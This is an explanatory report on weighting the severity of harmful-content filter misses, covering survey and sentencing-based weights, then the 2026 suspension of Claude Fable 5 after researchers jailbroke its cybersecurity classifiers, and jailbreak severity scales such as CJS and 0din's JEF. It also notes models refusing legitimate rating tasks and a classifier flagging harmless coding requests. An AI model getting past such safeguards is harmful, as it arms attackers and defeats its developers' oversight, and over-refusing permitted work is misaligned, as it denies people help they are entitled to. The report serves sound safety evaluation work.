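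A convincing test would run all the filters on the same set of items, with thresholds set to give each filter the same false-positive rate on real harmless traffic. Without matched thresholds, a filter could score best on severe harm just by blocking more of everything. The set would need severe cases from several subjects, including disguised ones, and severity labels comparable across subjects.

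The evaluation would also need enough severe cases. If one filter catches 90% of extreme requests and another catches 80%, and their misses are unrelated, about 200 extreme requests would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the evaluator published scores under several sets of weights, along with each filter's cumulative counts M₁ to M₄, readers could see whether any reasonable weights would change which filter scores best.

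Researchers could do some of this with existing data. FlexBench has about 250 prompts in each tier above benign, so Ding and colleagues could publish misses by tier at a fixed false-positive rate. Hu has released every model's decision on every item, so researchers would only have to add severity labels.

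## How severity weights are elicited and how far people agree

Such a test would need severity labels that mean the same thing across subjects, and a harm-weighted score also needs a number for each label. Researchers can get these numbers by surveying people, having experts or language models apply a written standard, or inferring them from the sentences courts impose.

Many of these methods reveal only the order of harms, but a harm-weighted score needs ratios, such as how many minor misses are as bad as one extreme miss. Weights of 1, 2 and 5 put minor, serious and extreme misses in the same order as weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, but Filter A scores better with the first set and Filter B scores better with the second.

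### Methods that give only an order

The simplest method is a rating scale. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked social media users how upsetting they would find various posts, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely". US participants gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and engagement abuse, such as clickbait, an average of 2.48. How many times worse the imagery appears depends on how the answers are numbered. The ratio is 1.9 with the answers numbered from 1 to 5, as they were here, but would be 2.5 if they were numbered from 0 to 4.

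A longer scale allows finer distinctions but still has a ceiling. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate 150 prompts to AI models from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked the top. A rater who thought a request for help with a pandemic pathogen was a thousand times worse than the trafficking question could not have expressed that on this scale.

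In a ranking task or card sort, participants arrange harms from most to least severe, sometimes with ties. Researchers can ask why one card went above another, so this is a good way to learn what people care about. But a ranking doesn't show how much more severe one harm is than the next.

Paired comparisons are easier for participants, who only have to say which of two harms is worse. A statistical model then turns the answers into a scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, each harm i has a value v_i, and

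P(i is judged worse than j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j)

Suppose 80 of 100 people say that a threat is worse than an insult, and 90 of 100 say that bomb instructions are worse than a threat. If the insult has a value of 1, the threat must have a value of 4, because 4/(4 + 1) is 80%, and the bomb instructions must have a value of 36, because 36/(36 + 4) is 90%. The model predicts that 36/(36 + 1), or about 97%, of people would call the bomb instructions worse than the insult, a prediction the researchers can check.

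The psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model assumes that each person's impression of a harm is normally distributed around a typical value. An 80% majority corresponds to a distance of 0.84 on his scale and a 90% majority to 1.28, so the three harms score 0, 0.84 and 2.12. The zero is arbitrary, so ratios between these scores are not meaningful.

The Bradley-Terry values of 1, 4 and 36 measure how consistently people judge one harm to be worse than another, not how much worse it is. If 98 of 100 people said that losing $1,000 was worse than losing $900, the larger loss would get a value 49 times as high, although it is only about 11% larger.

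Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that researchers should put severity levels in order without assigning them numbers. They note that curators of a database of AI incidents often rate the severity of the same incident differently, so precise numbers are frequently arbitrary. Their measure uses only ranks and shows how unevenly each type of harm is spread across the severity levels. They report that its ranking of harm types stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels. The measure may help a regulator decide which harms to tackle first, but an operator can't use it to decide whether catching 7 more extreme requests and 23 more serious ones makes up for missing 250 more minor ones.

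### Methods that give ratios

In magnitude estimation, the researcher gives a reference harm a number, say 10 for a stolen bicycle, and asks people to score other harms in proportion. A harm that seems twice as bad gets 20, and scores have no upper limit. The method works only if people think in ratios. A few participants also usually enter enormous numbers, which can dominate an average.

Trade-off questions measure the weight more directly. A researcher might ask whether it is worse for a filter to miss one set of bomb instructions or ten threats. If the participant says missing the bomb instructions is worse, the researcher raises the number of threats until the participant considers the two options equally bad. If that happens at 200 threats, the bomb instructions have 200 times the weight of one threat.

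Researchers can check whether a participant's answers are consistent. If a participant says that one threat is as bad as 20 insults and one set of bomb instructions is as bad as 200 threats, then one set of bomb instructions should be as bad as 4,000 insults. If the participant says 500 insults instead, the answers imply incompatible weights. Other participants may say that no number of insults would be as bad as one set of bomb instructions. No finite weight can represent that view, and these participants would probably prefer separate severity tiers.

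### Rubrics for experts and language models

A rubric describes each severity level, and the rater picks the level that fits. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a five-level rubric with 272 experts in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each level over the next five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

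The rubric has thresholds for different kinds of harm. For example, "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The catastrophic level equates one death with about $100,000. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe implied roughly $100 million per death, a thousand times as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, which the rubric rates the same as a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million.

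Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 also hides large differences. False information had an average severity of 3.44 and dangerous AI capabilities 3.49, a difference of about 1%. But the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If catastrophe were weighted so heavily that the other levels barely affected the score, dangerous capabilities would score about 1.7 times as high as false information.

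Rubrics can also help rank similar requests by harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets criteria for deciding which of two nearly identical prompts is more harmful, but not by how much. A prompt about grooming children under 12 should rate higher than one about teenagers aged 14 to 16, and a question about self-injury should rate lower if the user wants to avoid the risks.

Developers increasingly have a language model apply the rubric, as the MME-Safety benchmark does with GPT-4o. A model can label thousands of items cheaply, but as with a person's scores, a score twice as high does not necessarily mean twice the severity.

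### Why some online harms seem worse than others

In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, of whom 40 were experts (including 31 at two technology companies) and 12 were ordinary social media users. Each person sorted 20 cards by severity. Each card named a category, such as hate speech or hard drug sales, and gave written examples. The researchers didn't show real posts because some would have been traumatic to see and others illegal to possess.

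They identified four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to someone's reputation or relationships) and financial. One post can cause several of these. For example, sharing someone's sexual images without consent can cause distress, damage relationships and lead to the victim losing a job. Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe, though one expert warned that people underrate emotional harm.

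The researchers also found eight dimensions that affect severity. Participants generally considered a harm worse if it affected many people, if the victims were vulnerable or had no choice, or if it required urgent action. Their judgments also depended on the poster's apparent intent, on their own experiences, and on whether they were thinking of the person targeted or of someone who saw the post. The eighth dimension is whether the harm happens in public or in private, and participants disagreed about which is worse. The paper also describes the medium as a factor but doesn't count it among the eight; 27 participants thought images and video were worse than text.

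Almost everyone put direct harm to children at the top. Participants did not consider common harms more severe than rare ones. They also didn't think legality determined severity, and even those with legal expertise agreed.

Scheuerman and colleagues say they can't rank harms quantitatively or show how much worse one harm is than another. Their framework is more useful for writing a rubric, though adding a point for each dimension would be too simple because participants thought some dimensions compound. In their view, an attack on many children is worse than adding its scale to the victims' vulnerability would suggest.

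### What people would fine a poster

Jiang and colleagues looked for ratios of severity between types of content in their survey of 1,696 internet users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the US and Vietnam. Besides asking how upsetting a post was, they asked participants how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. Participants could enter any amount, including zero. Each person judged 33 of 66 types of content, and the researchers rescaled the two amounts for each type and averaged them to get its severity.

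Engagement abuse ranked least severe in six countries and second least severe in Egypt and Vietnam. In every country, most of the six most severe types were mass-scale harms such as terrorism, and at least one of the six involved a vulnerable group such as children. Across the whole sample, harms to vulnerable groups had a median rank of 10 out of 66, compared with 60.5 for spam and other platform abuse.

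Severity rose faster and faster towards the top of each country's ranking. The researchers fitted the curve

y = A × e^(kx)

where y is the severity of a type of content and x is its place counting from the bottom. The growth rate k ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam. According to these curves, the most severe type was about 2.7 times as bad as the least severe in India and 7.5 times as bad in Vietnam. The US curve gives a ratio of 6.6, but the actual US averages for child exploitation imagery and engagement abuse differ by a factor of almost 15, so the curve understates the spread at the ends.

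Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary rating scales hide this steep rise. That is plausible, but people using their rating scale also answered a different question, about how upsetting the content was, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The shape of the curve also depends on which 66 types are on the list, since adding ten more varieties of spam would have lengthened its flat end.

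The ratio of 15 is uncertain for another reason. To compare people who used different currencies and amounts, the researchers rescaled each person's answers with the formula

rescaled x = 550,000 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Subtracting the minimum changes the ratios. Someone who entered fines of $100, $200 and $1,000 thought the third post was 5 times as bad as the second, but after rescaling it is 9 times as bad. The researchers also capped the top 5% of answers, after some participants entered fines as high as $10^17, and averaged the answers of people who disagreed about the order. Both of these steps narrow the gaps. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 15.

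### Harassment and harm that builds up

In the first survey for *Online Harassment*, Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023) asked 340 Americans to imagine being the target of 11 kinds of harassment and to rate the physical, sexual and psychological harm of each from 1 to 7. Sharing someone's sexual photos had the highest average across the three ratings (4.87), followed by doxxing (4.56), which here meant posting a person's home address with a threat. Insults had the lowest (2.40). Sexual photos and doxxing were almost tied on psychological harm alone, at 6.31 and 6.29, so the difference in their overall scores depends on giving the three kinds of harm equal weight.

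Women and older people tended to rate harassment as more harmful. People's own experience of being harassed had no consistent effect.

In a second survey of 615 people, participants rated repeated harassment as more psychologically and sexually harmful than a single incident, but harassment by a group as no worse than harassment by one person. *How people are harmed online*, a study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, also suggests that repetition matters. Researchers interviewed 55 adults, 46 of whom said that something online had significantly harmed them. The most severe harm seemed to come from cumulative exposure, such as constantly seeing unrealistic body shapes, although participants found it easier to recognise harm from a single incident.

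A score that gives each post its own weight would miss much of this harm. A filter that lets through a thousand mildly harmful posts gets the same total whether a thousand people see one each or one person sees them all.

### Crime indices built on surveys and sentences

Criminologists have tried to weight harms for decades. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked students, police officers and juvenile court judges to give each offence a number in proportion to its seriousness, a method called magnitude estimation. In the resulting index, a death counts 26 times as much as a minor injury. The raters were not a cross-section of the public. *The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures of crime* (2024) notes that critics consider weights based on public perception inconsistent.

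Later indices mostly base their weights on court sentences. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, observed in 2017 that opinion was moving towards court sentencing as the most democratically "objective" basis for comparing offences, and cited Canada's index as an example. Days in prison can be meaningfully compared as ratios, and the figures are available for hundreds of offences.

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index takes its weights from the starting points in sentencing guidelines, before a judge adjusts for the individual offender. Homicide starts at 15 years, so it scores 5,475 days. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that average sentences would be a poorer measure of harm because they depend heavily on the offender's previous convictions.

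The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) chose actual sentences for its Crime Severity Score, partly because the guidelines left out too many offences. ONS (2016) calculates each weight as

weight = (custody rate × average days in custody) + (community order rate × equivalent days) + (fine rate × equivalent days)

Each rate is the share of sentences that take that form. A medium community order counts as 15 days, and each £88 of a fine counts as one day. Suppose 20% of sentences for an offence are prison terms averaging 300 days, 50% are medium community orders and 30% are fines averaging £176. The weight is then 60 + 7.5 + 0.6, or about 68.

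The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also considered basing its weights on surveys of public perception or estimates of the cost of crime. It rejected them because the methods were too complex for users to follow or the data weren't detailed enough. It argued that criminal sentences reflect laws that Parliament passes on the public's behalf.

The weights run from 3 for possessing cannabis to 7,979 for homicide, and some are surprising. The Independent reported that robbery scores 746 and child abduction only 293, while immigration offences, at 447, slightly outweigh arson, at 439. Child abduction scores low because the category covers a parent or other person taking a child without permission but without force. Taking a child by force counts as kidnapping.

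A more general problem is that courts punish blame as well as harm. An accident and a murder can cause the same harm but lead to very different sentences. The fines in Jiang and colleagues' survey may also reflect blame. Sentences are also limited by the length of a lifetime. ONS set the sentence for murder at 30 years, and a comparable scale for AI misuse would leave little room to weight help with a mass-casualty weapon far above help with a single killing.

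*The risk of negative feedback loops* raises a different objection to basing weights on average sentences. Studies in England and Wales have found that courts sentence ethnic minority offenders more harshly for drug crimes, even after accounting for other factors. Those harsher sentences could inflate the weight on drug offences, send more police to areas with large minority populations, and produce more convictions that feed into the next set of weights. The paper points out that the weight for drug trafficking rose from 513 to 667 when ONS updated its data, but it doesn't measure such a loop. It found no evidence of the same problem in the Cambridge index. A platform that based its severity weights on its own past penalties would risk a similar loop.

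The same paper cites a 2017 comparison of the two indices by the criminologist Matthew Ashby, who found that they gave markedly different totals for the same areas and advised against using them interchangeably. He saw no reason to prefer either, but thought both were better than plain counts.

ONS found that its severity score and the ordinary crime rate followed similar national trends over 14 years, and concluded that the score added little at that level. Weighting mattered more locally. In Nottinghamshire, the crime rate rose by 5% between 2013 and 2016 while the severity score rose by 30%, because violent and sexual offences increased and some common kinds of theft fell. Better recording by the police probably explains part of the rise. ONS updated the weights in 2021 and still publishes the score. Its *Crime Severity Score* (2025) covers the year to March 2025.

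### How far people agree

People in different countries broadly agree on how online harms rank by severity. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, the correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But for 18 of the 66 types of harm, at least two countries' rankings differed by 33 places or more. The gap was 45 places for the sexualisation of minors and for depictions of self-injury, and 43 for cannabis sales.

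Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. Each type had only about 100 ratings per country, and many types in the middle of the ranking had similar scores, so a small change in a type's average could move it many places. The researchers sorted the countries into five clusters, but these aren't very distinct. The US and the Philippines are in different clusters but correlated at 0.84, slightly higher than Vietnam and Indonesia (0.81), which are in the same cluster.

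Countries agreed most about the harms at the top and bottom of the list. Li, Mire and colleagues found something similar among their American raters, who disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. The pattern is partly a result of the arithmetic, because a type of content can come first in a combined ranking only if most countries put it near the top, and a prompt can average 95 out of 100 only if nearly everyone rates it highly. It is still useful for anyone who wants a separate tier for extreme harm, since people are more likely to agree on what belongs there.

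There is little evidence on how experts and lay people differ in ranking severity. Scheuerman and colleagues noticed that ordinary users ranked the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than industry experts did. Some participants reasoned that viewers could choose whether to act on such content, a view that people with experience of eating disorders might dispute. But only 12 ordinary users took part, and the researchers did not measure the difference.

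Experts also disagree among themselves. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by rated severity.

Balancing a panel by age, sex and politics wouldn't remove much of the disagreement. In Li, Mire and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompt explained 27.3%. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving immediate physical dangers, such as harm to children, than to those involving psychological or social harm. Weights based on the raters' average scores would therefore favour filters that catch physical threats well.

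Language models only roughly match people's judgments of severity. Li, Mire and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, and the levels correlated at 0.59 with people's average ratings. That may understate the agreement, because the researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. They also asked models to predict individual people's ratings on the 100-point scale. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 26 points, compared with 39 for random guesses. Its error fell to 20 points when it was given examples of the same person's other ratings, so part of the original error came from differences between people rather than from misestimating the average rating.

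WildGuard, a guard model, did much worse. Its probabilities were off by 36 points and its safe-or-unsafe labels by 40, slightly more than random guesses. Its developers trained it to recognise harmful prompts, so this is mainly another sign that confidence is a poor substitute for severity. Some general models refused some of the rating tasks; Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9%. If a model tends to refuse the worst items, dropping the refused items removes the cases that matter most for severity weights.

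### How much disagreement a score can bear

If one filter is better than another at every level of severity, it scores higher even when people disagree a lot about the weights. In BingoGuard's results, for instance, nearly every pair of filters stays in the same order under any weights that never decrease as severity rises. In such cases, people need to agree only on the order of the severity levels, which they mostly do.

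Filters A and B are harder to rank because each does better at different severity levels. Filter B scores better overall when 23s + 7e is above 250, where s and e are the weights on serious and extreme misses relative to a minor one. If people agree that s is 2, for example, Filter B scores better only when e is above about 29.

The elicitation method can easily change which filter wins. Suppose a minor miss gets the weight of the least severe item in each source, an extreme miss gets the weight of the most severe, and a serious miss gets the geometric mean of the two (10 if the weights are 1 and 100). Filter B then wins whenever the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest is above about 21.

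| Source of weights | Most and least severe items | Ratio | Better filter |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, US, five-point scale | Child exploitation imagery; engagement abuse | 1.9 | A |
| Schoenebeck and colleagues, seven-point scale | Sharing sexual photos; insults | 2.0 | A |
| Jiang and colleagues, US, amounts of money | Child exploitation imagery; engagement abuse | 15 | A |
| Sellin and Wolfgang, magnitude estimation | Death; minor injury | 26 | B |
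| ONS, actual sentences | Homicide; cannabis possession | 2,660 | B |

The table shows that the choice of source can matter more than the choice of country. The curves for all eight countries in Jiang and colleagues' survey have ratios below 8, so Filter A would score better under all of them. The table doesn't show that one method always gives steeper weights than another, because the sources cover different harms.

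The result can also depend on how an evaluator combines people's answers. Suppose five people all count a serious miss as 2 minor ones. Four of them count an extreme miss as 10 minor ones, and the fifth counts it as 1,000. The average weight on an extreme miss is 208, which favours Filter B, but the median is 10, which favours Filter A. Filter A is also the better filter under four of the five people's own weights. An evaluator should choose between the average and the median before seeing the filters' results, and report how many participants' own weights favour each filter.

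## Rating jailbreaks by severity after the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The weights discussed so far apply to single misses. A jailbreak can produce many misses, so its severity also depends on how many kinds of request it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how many people know about it. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe one jailbreak was, and users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic and several other companies then began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks.

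### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, which is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

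Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed them with US officials.

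Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called the administration on the night of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies had called by the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

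On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

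### What the two sides were measuring

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because it unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution.

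Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed sources. One, described as familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

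Anthropic seems to have focused on how dangerous the jailbreak's outputs were, while officials focused on how dangerous the model behind the filter was. If researchers could get past the safeguards, someone else might too, and reach abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about the outputs but provides little evidence about the risk from the model itself. Its better evidence on that risk is that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time it returned. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

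Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. A shared scale might have made it obvious in June that the two sides disagreed about the model rather than the outputs, though it probably wouldn't have settled how likely a worse jailbreak was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is informational, and CJS-1 through CJS-4 run from low to critical. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

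| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
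| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the jailbreak's output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much expertise in prompting language models the attacker needs. If a jailbreak produces a mixture of real and imaginary vulnerabilities that only an expert can tell apart, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

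The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the rater can raise the calculated level but not lower it. The rater might raise it if the calculation seems to understate the risk, for example because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

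*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields only a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each "several times more serious than the last". "Several times" is too vague to use as a severity weight. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 27 CJS-1 jailbreaks, but if the factor is ten, it is as bad as 1,000. Like many of the rating methods in the previous section, the scale at best gives a reliable order of severity.

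By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0, or very close to it, since weaker models could do the same things. An official might worry about what the next jailbreak could reach, but the draft has no axis for that. Breadth comes closest, but it covers only the tasks a known technique works on. The rater could perhaps use their discretion to go above the calculated level, though the draft doesn't make clear whether that discretion applies once scoring has stopped at zero.

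### Log4Shell and a baseline that moves

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on what attackers can already do. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a severe vulnerability in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of companies used. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model so that it finds the flaw.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives attackers a new capability and gets a higher rating. The third version is set today. The model does exactly the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

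This makes CJS a measure of added harm, which is sensible for a developer to use when deciding what to fix first. A filter that blocks information available from any scanner prevents little harm and hinders people trying to repair their systems. Severity ratings such as MME-Safety's ten-point scale don't account for whether the information is available elsewhere.

The moving baseline could lead several developers with the same weakness to each underrate it. Suppose jailbreaks of five companies' models all produce the same attack tool. Each company could say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers can get the tool from the other four, and rate it CJS-0, even though fixing all five would deny attackers the tool. Anthropic says the comparison should include weaker AI models, but doesn't say whether to count what those models produce only after a jailbreak. Excluding such outputs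 would avoid most of the problem.

Ratings can also go up with time. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability, then gets the full score once someone posts it online. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and an old level may be too high or too low.

The discoverability rule could also discourage responsible reporting, because a jailbreak gets a lower rating if the researcher tells only the developer than if they publish it. This is reasonable if the rating is only a guide to how urgent the danger is. But if developers also used it to set rewards or decide who gets credit, they would reward private reporting less than publication. They could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when they calculate a reward.

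### What CVSS adds up

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, as a precedent. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns CVSS, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Unlike a CJS level, the CVSS base score doesn't depend on which tools attackers have. Log4Shell, for example, still has the maximum score of 10 that it got in 2021.

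A long-standing criticism of CVSS is that it does arithmetic on ratings that only express an order. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a vulnerability's effect on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The formula replaces these words with 0, 0.22 and 0.56. For a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, without a password or any action by the victim, and that affects only the vulnerable component, the score is

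score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 3.887

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A are the numbers for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and at least one must be above zero.

A flaw with a high effect on confidentiality alone scores 7.5, while one with a low effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.3. If "low" were worth 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the first. An analyst can't tell from the words "low" and "high" which number is right. Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced this formula with scores based on experts' comparisons of groups of vulnerabilities. That is an improvement, but experts' comparisons are also more reliable for showing which group is worse than for showing how much worse it is.

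Adding the four CJS scores is open to the same objection, though it has a better defence. The harm from a jailbreak is plausibly a product. It depends on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, multiplied by how many tasks it works on, by how easily people can use it and by how many can get hold of it. Let g, b, w and d be the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If each extra point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same factor c, then

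harm = constant × c^(g + b + w + d)

Adding the points is then correct, and harm grows exponentially with the total, as Anthropic intends. The formula also justifies stopping at zero capability gain, because the product is zero if the jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker can do, regardless of the other factors.

The scheme's weakness is that it assumes a point is worth the same on every axis. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies harm by 10 and a point of discoverability multiplies it by 2. Two jailbreaks start out equal, then one rises two points on capability gain and the other rises two points on discoverability. The first is now 100 times as harmful and the second 4 times, but both have the same total. Anthropic would need evidence about real attacks to know whether the axes are this unequal, and the draft includes none.

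Because of the floor, a rater can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it if a widely known, easy trick with a very small capability gain seems to have scored too high. For a scale meant to guide emergency responses, overrating a jailbreak may be better than underrating it, but it means some developers will spend time on jailbreaks that barely matter.

### Severity without evidence of attacks

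Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS measures theoretical severity and leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. It cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC as the basis for federal deadlines. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

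CJS partly addresses this complaint, since ease of weaponization and discoverability both help predict how soon a jailbreak might lead to an attack. But none of the four axes measures whether people are already using the jailbreak, although developers can look for this in their own traffic. Anthropic does mention active use in its response plans. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

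Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's production systems than on a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so each customer would have to adjust the rating. Most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores this way, and Resilient Cyber expects the same with jailbreak ratings.

### 0din's framework and the Frontier Model Forum's proposal

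The company 0din, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a more mechanical method. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, and S is the share of tested subjects on which it works. If the technique can't be redirected to other kinds of content, S is zero. Q is the average quality of the prohibited output, from 0 to 1. In 0din's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces outputs with an average quality of 80% scores 6.95.

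These inputs are measured shares and test results, so the objection to adding up words like "low" and "high" mostly doesn't apply. An outsider with the same prompts and models could also check the result, because 0din publishes its scoring software. But 0din still chose the weights, and it gives no reason for the exact numbers. It counts a technique's reach across vendors more heavily than its reach across models.

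The score counts every subject equally, which is the larger problem for anyone interested in harm. 0din's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven subjects, including nerve agents, anthrax and the reproduction of text from *Harry Potter*. Suppose one technique makes every model from all five vendors reproduce the *Harry Potter* text perfectly but works on no other subject. Its score is 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.3), or 7.0. A technique that produces perfect instructions for weaponizing anthrax, but from only one of the 31 models that 0din tests, scores about 3.5.

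0din would presumably answer that it ranks techniques, and that most good techniques can be applied to any subject. That is a fair reason to weight breadth heavily, but it doesn't help with techniques that can't be applied to other subjects, like the two in this example. A developer deciding which of these to fix first should ignore their JEF scores.

JEF and CJS can also disagree about jailbreaks that work on many companies' models. Such a technique gets a high JEF score because it affects many vendors, but it could get a low CJS score if the rater decides that each model adds little to what attackers can get from the others. 0din makes only a small allowance for what is already available. It requires a technique to work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which it considers too willing to produce prohibited content.

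In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. If the Forum's members adopt the system, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several of their models could expect the companies to rate it by the same criteria.

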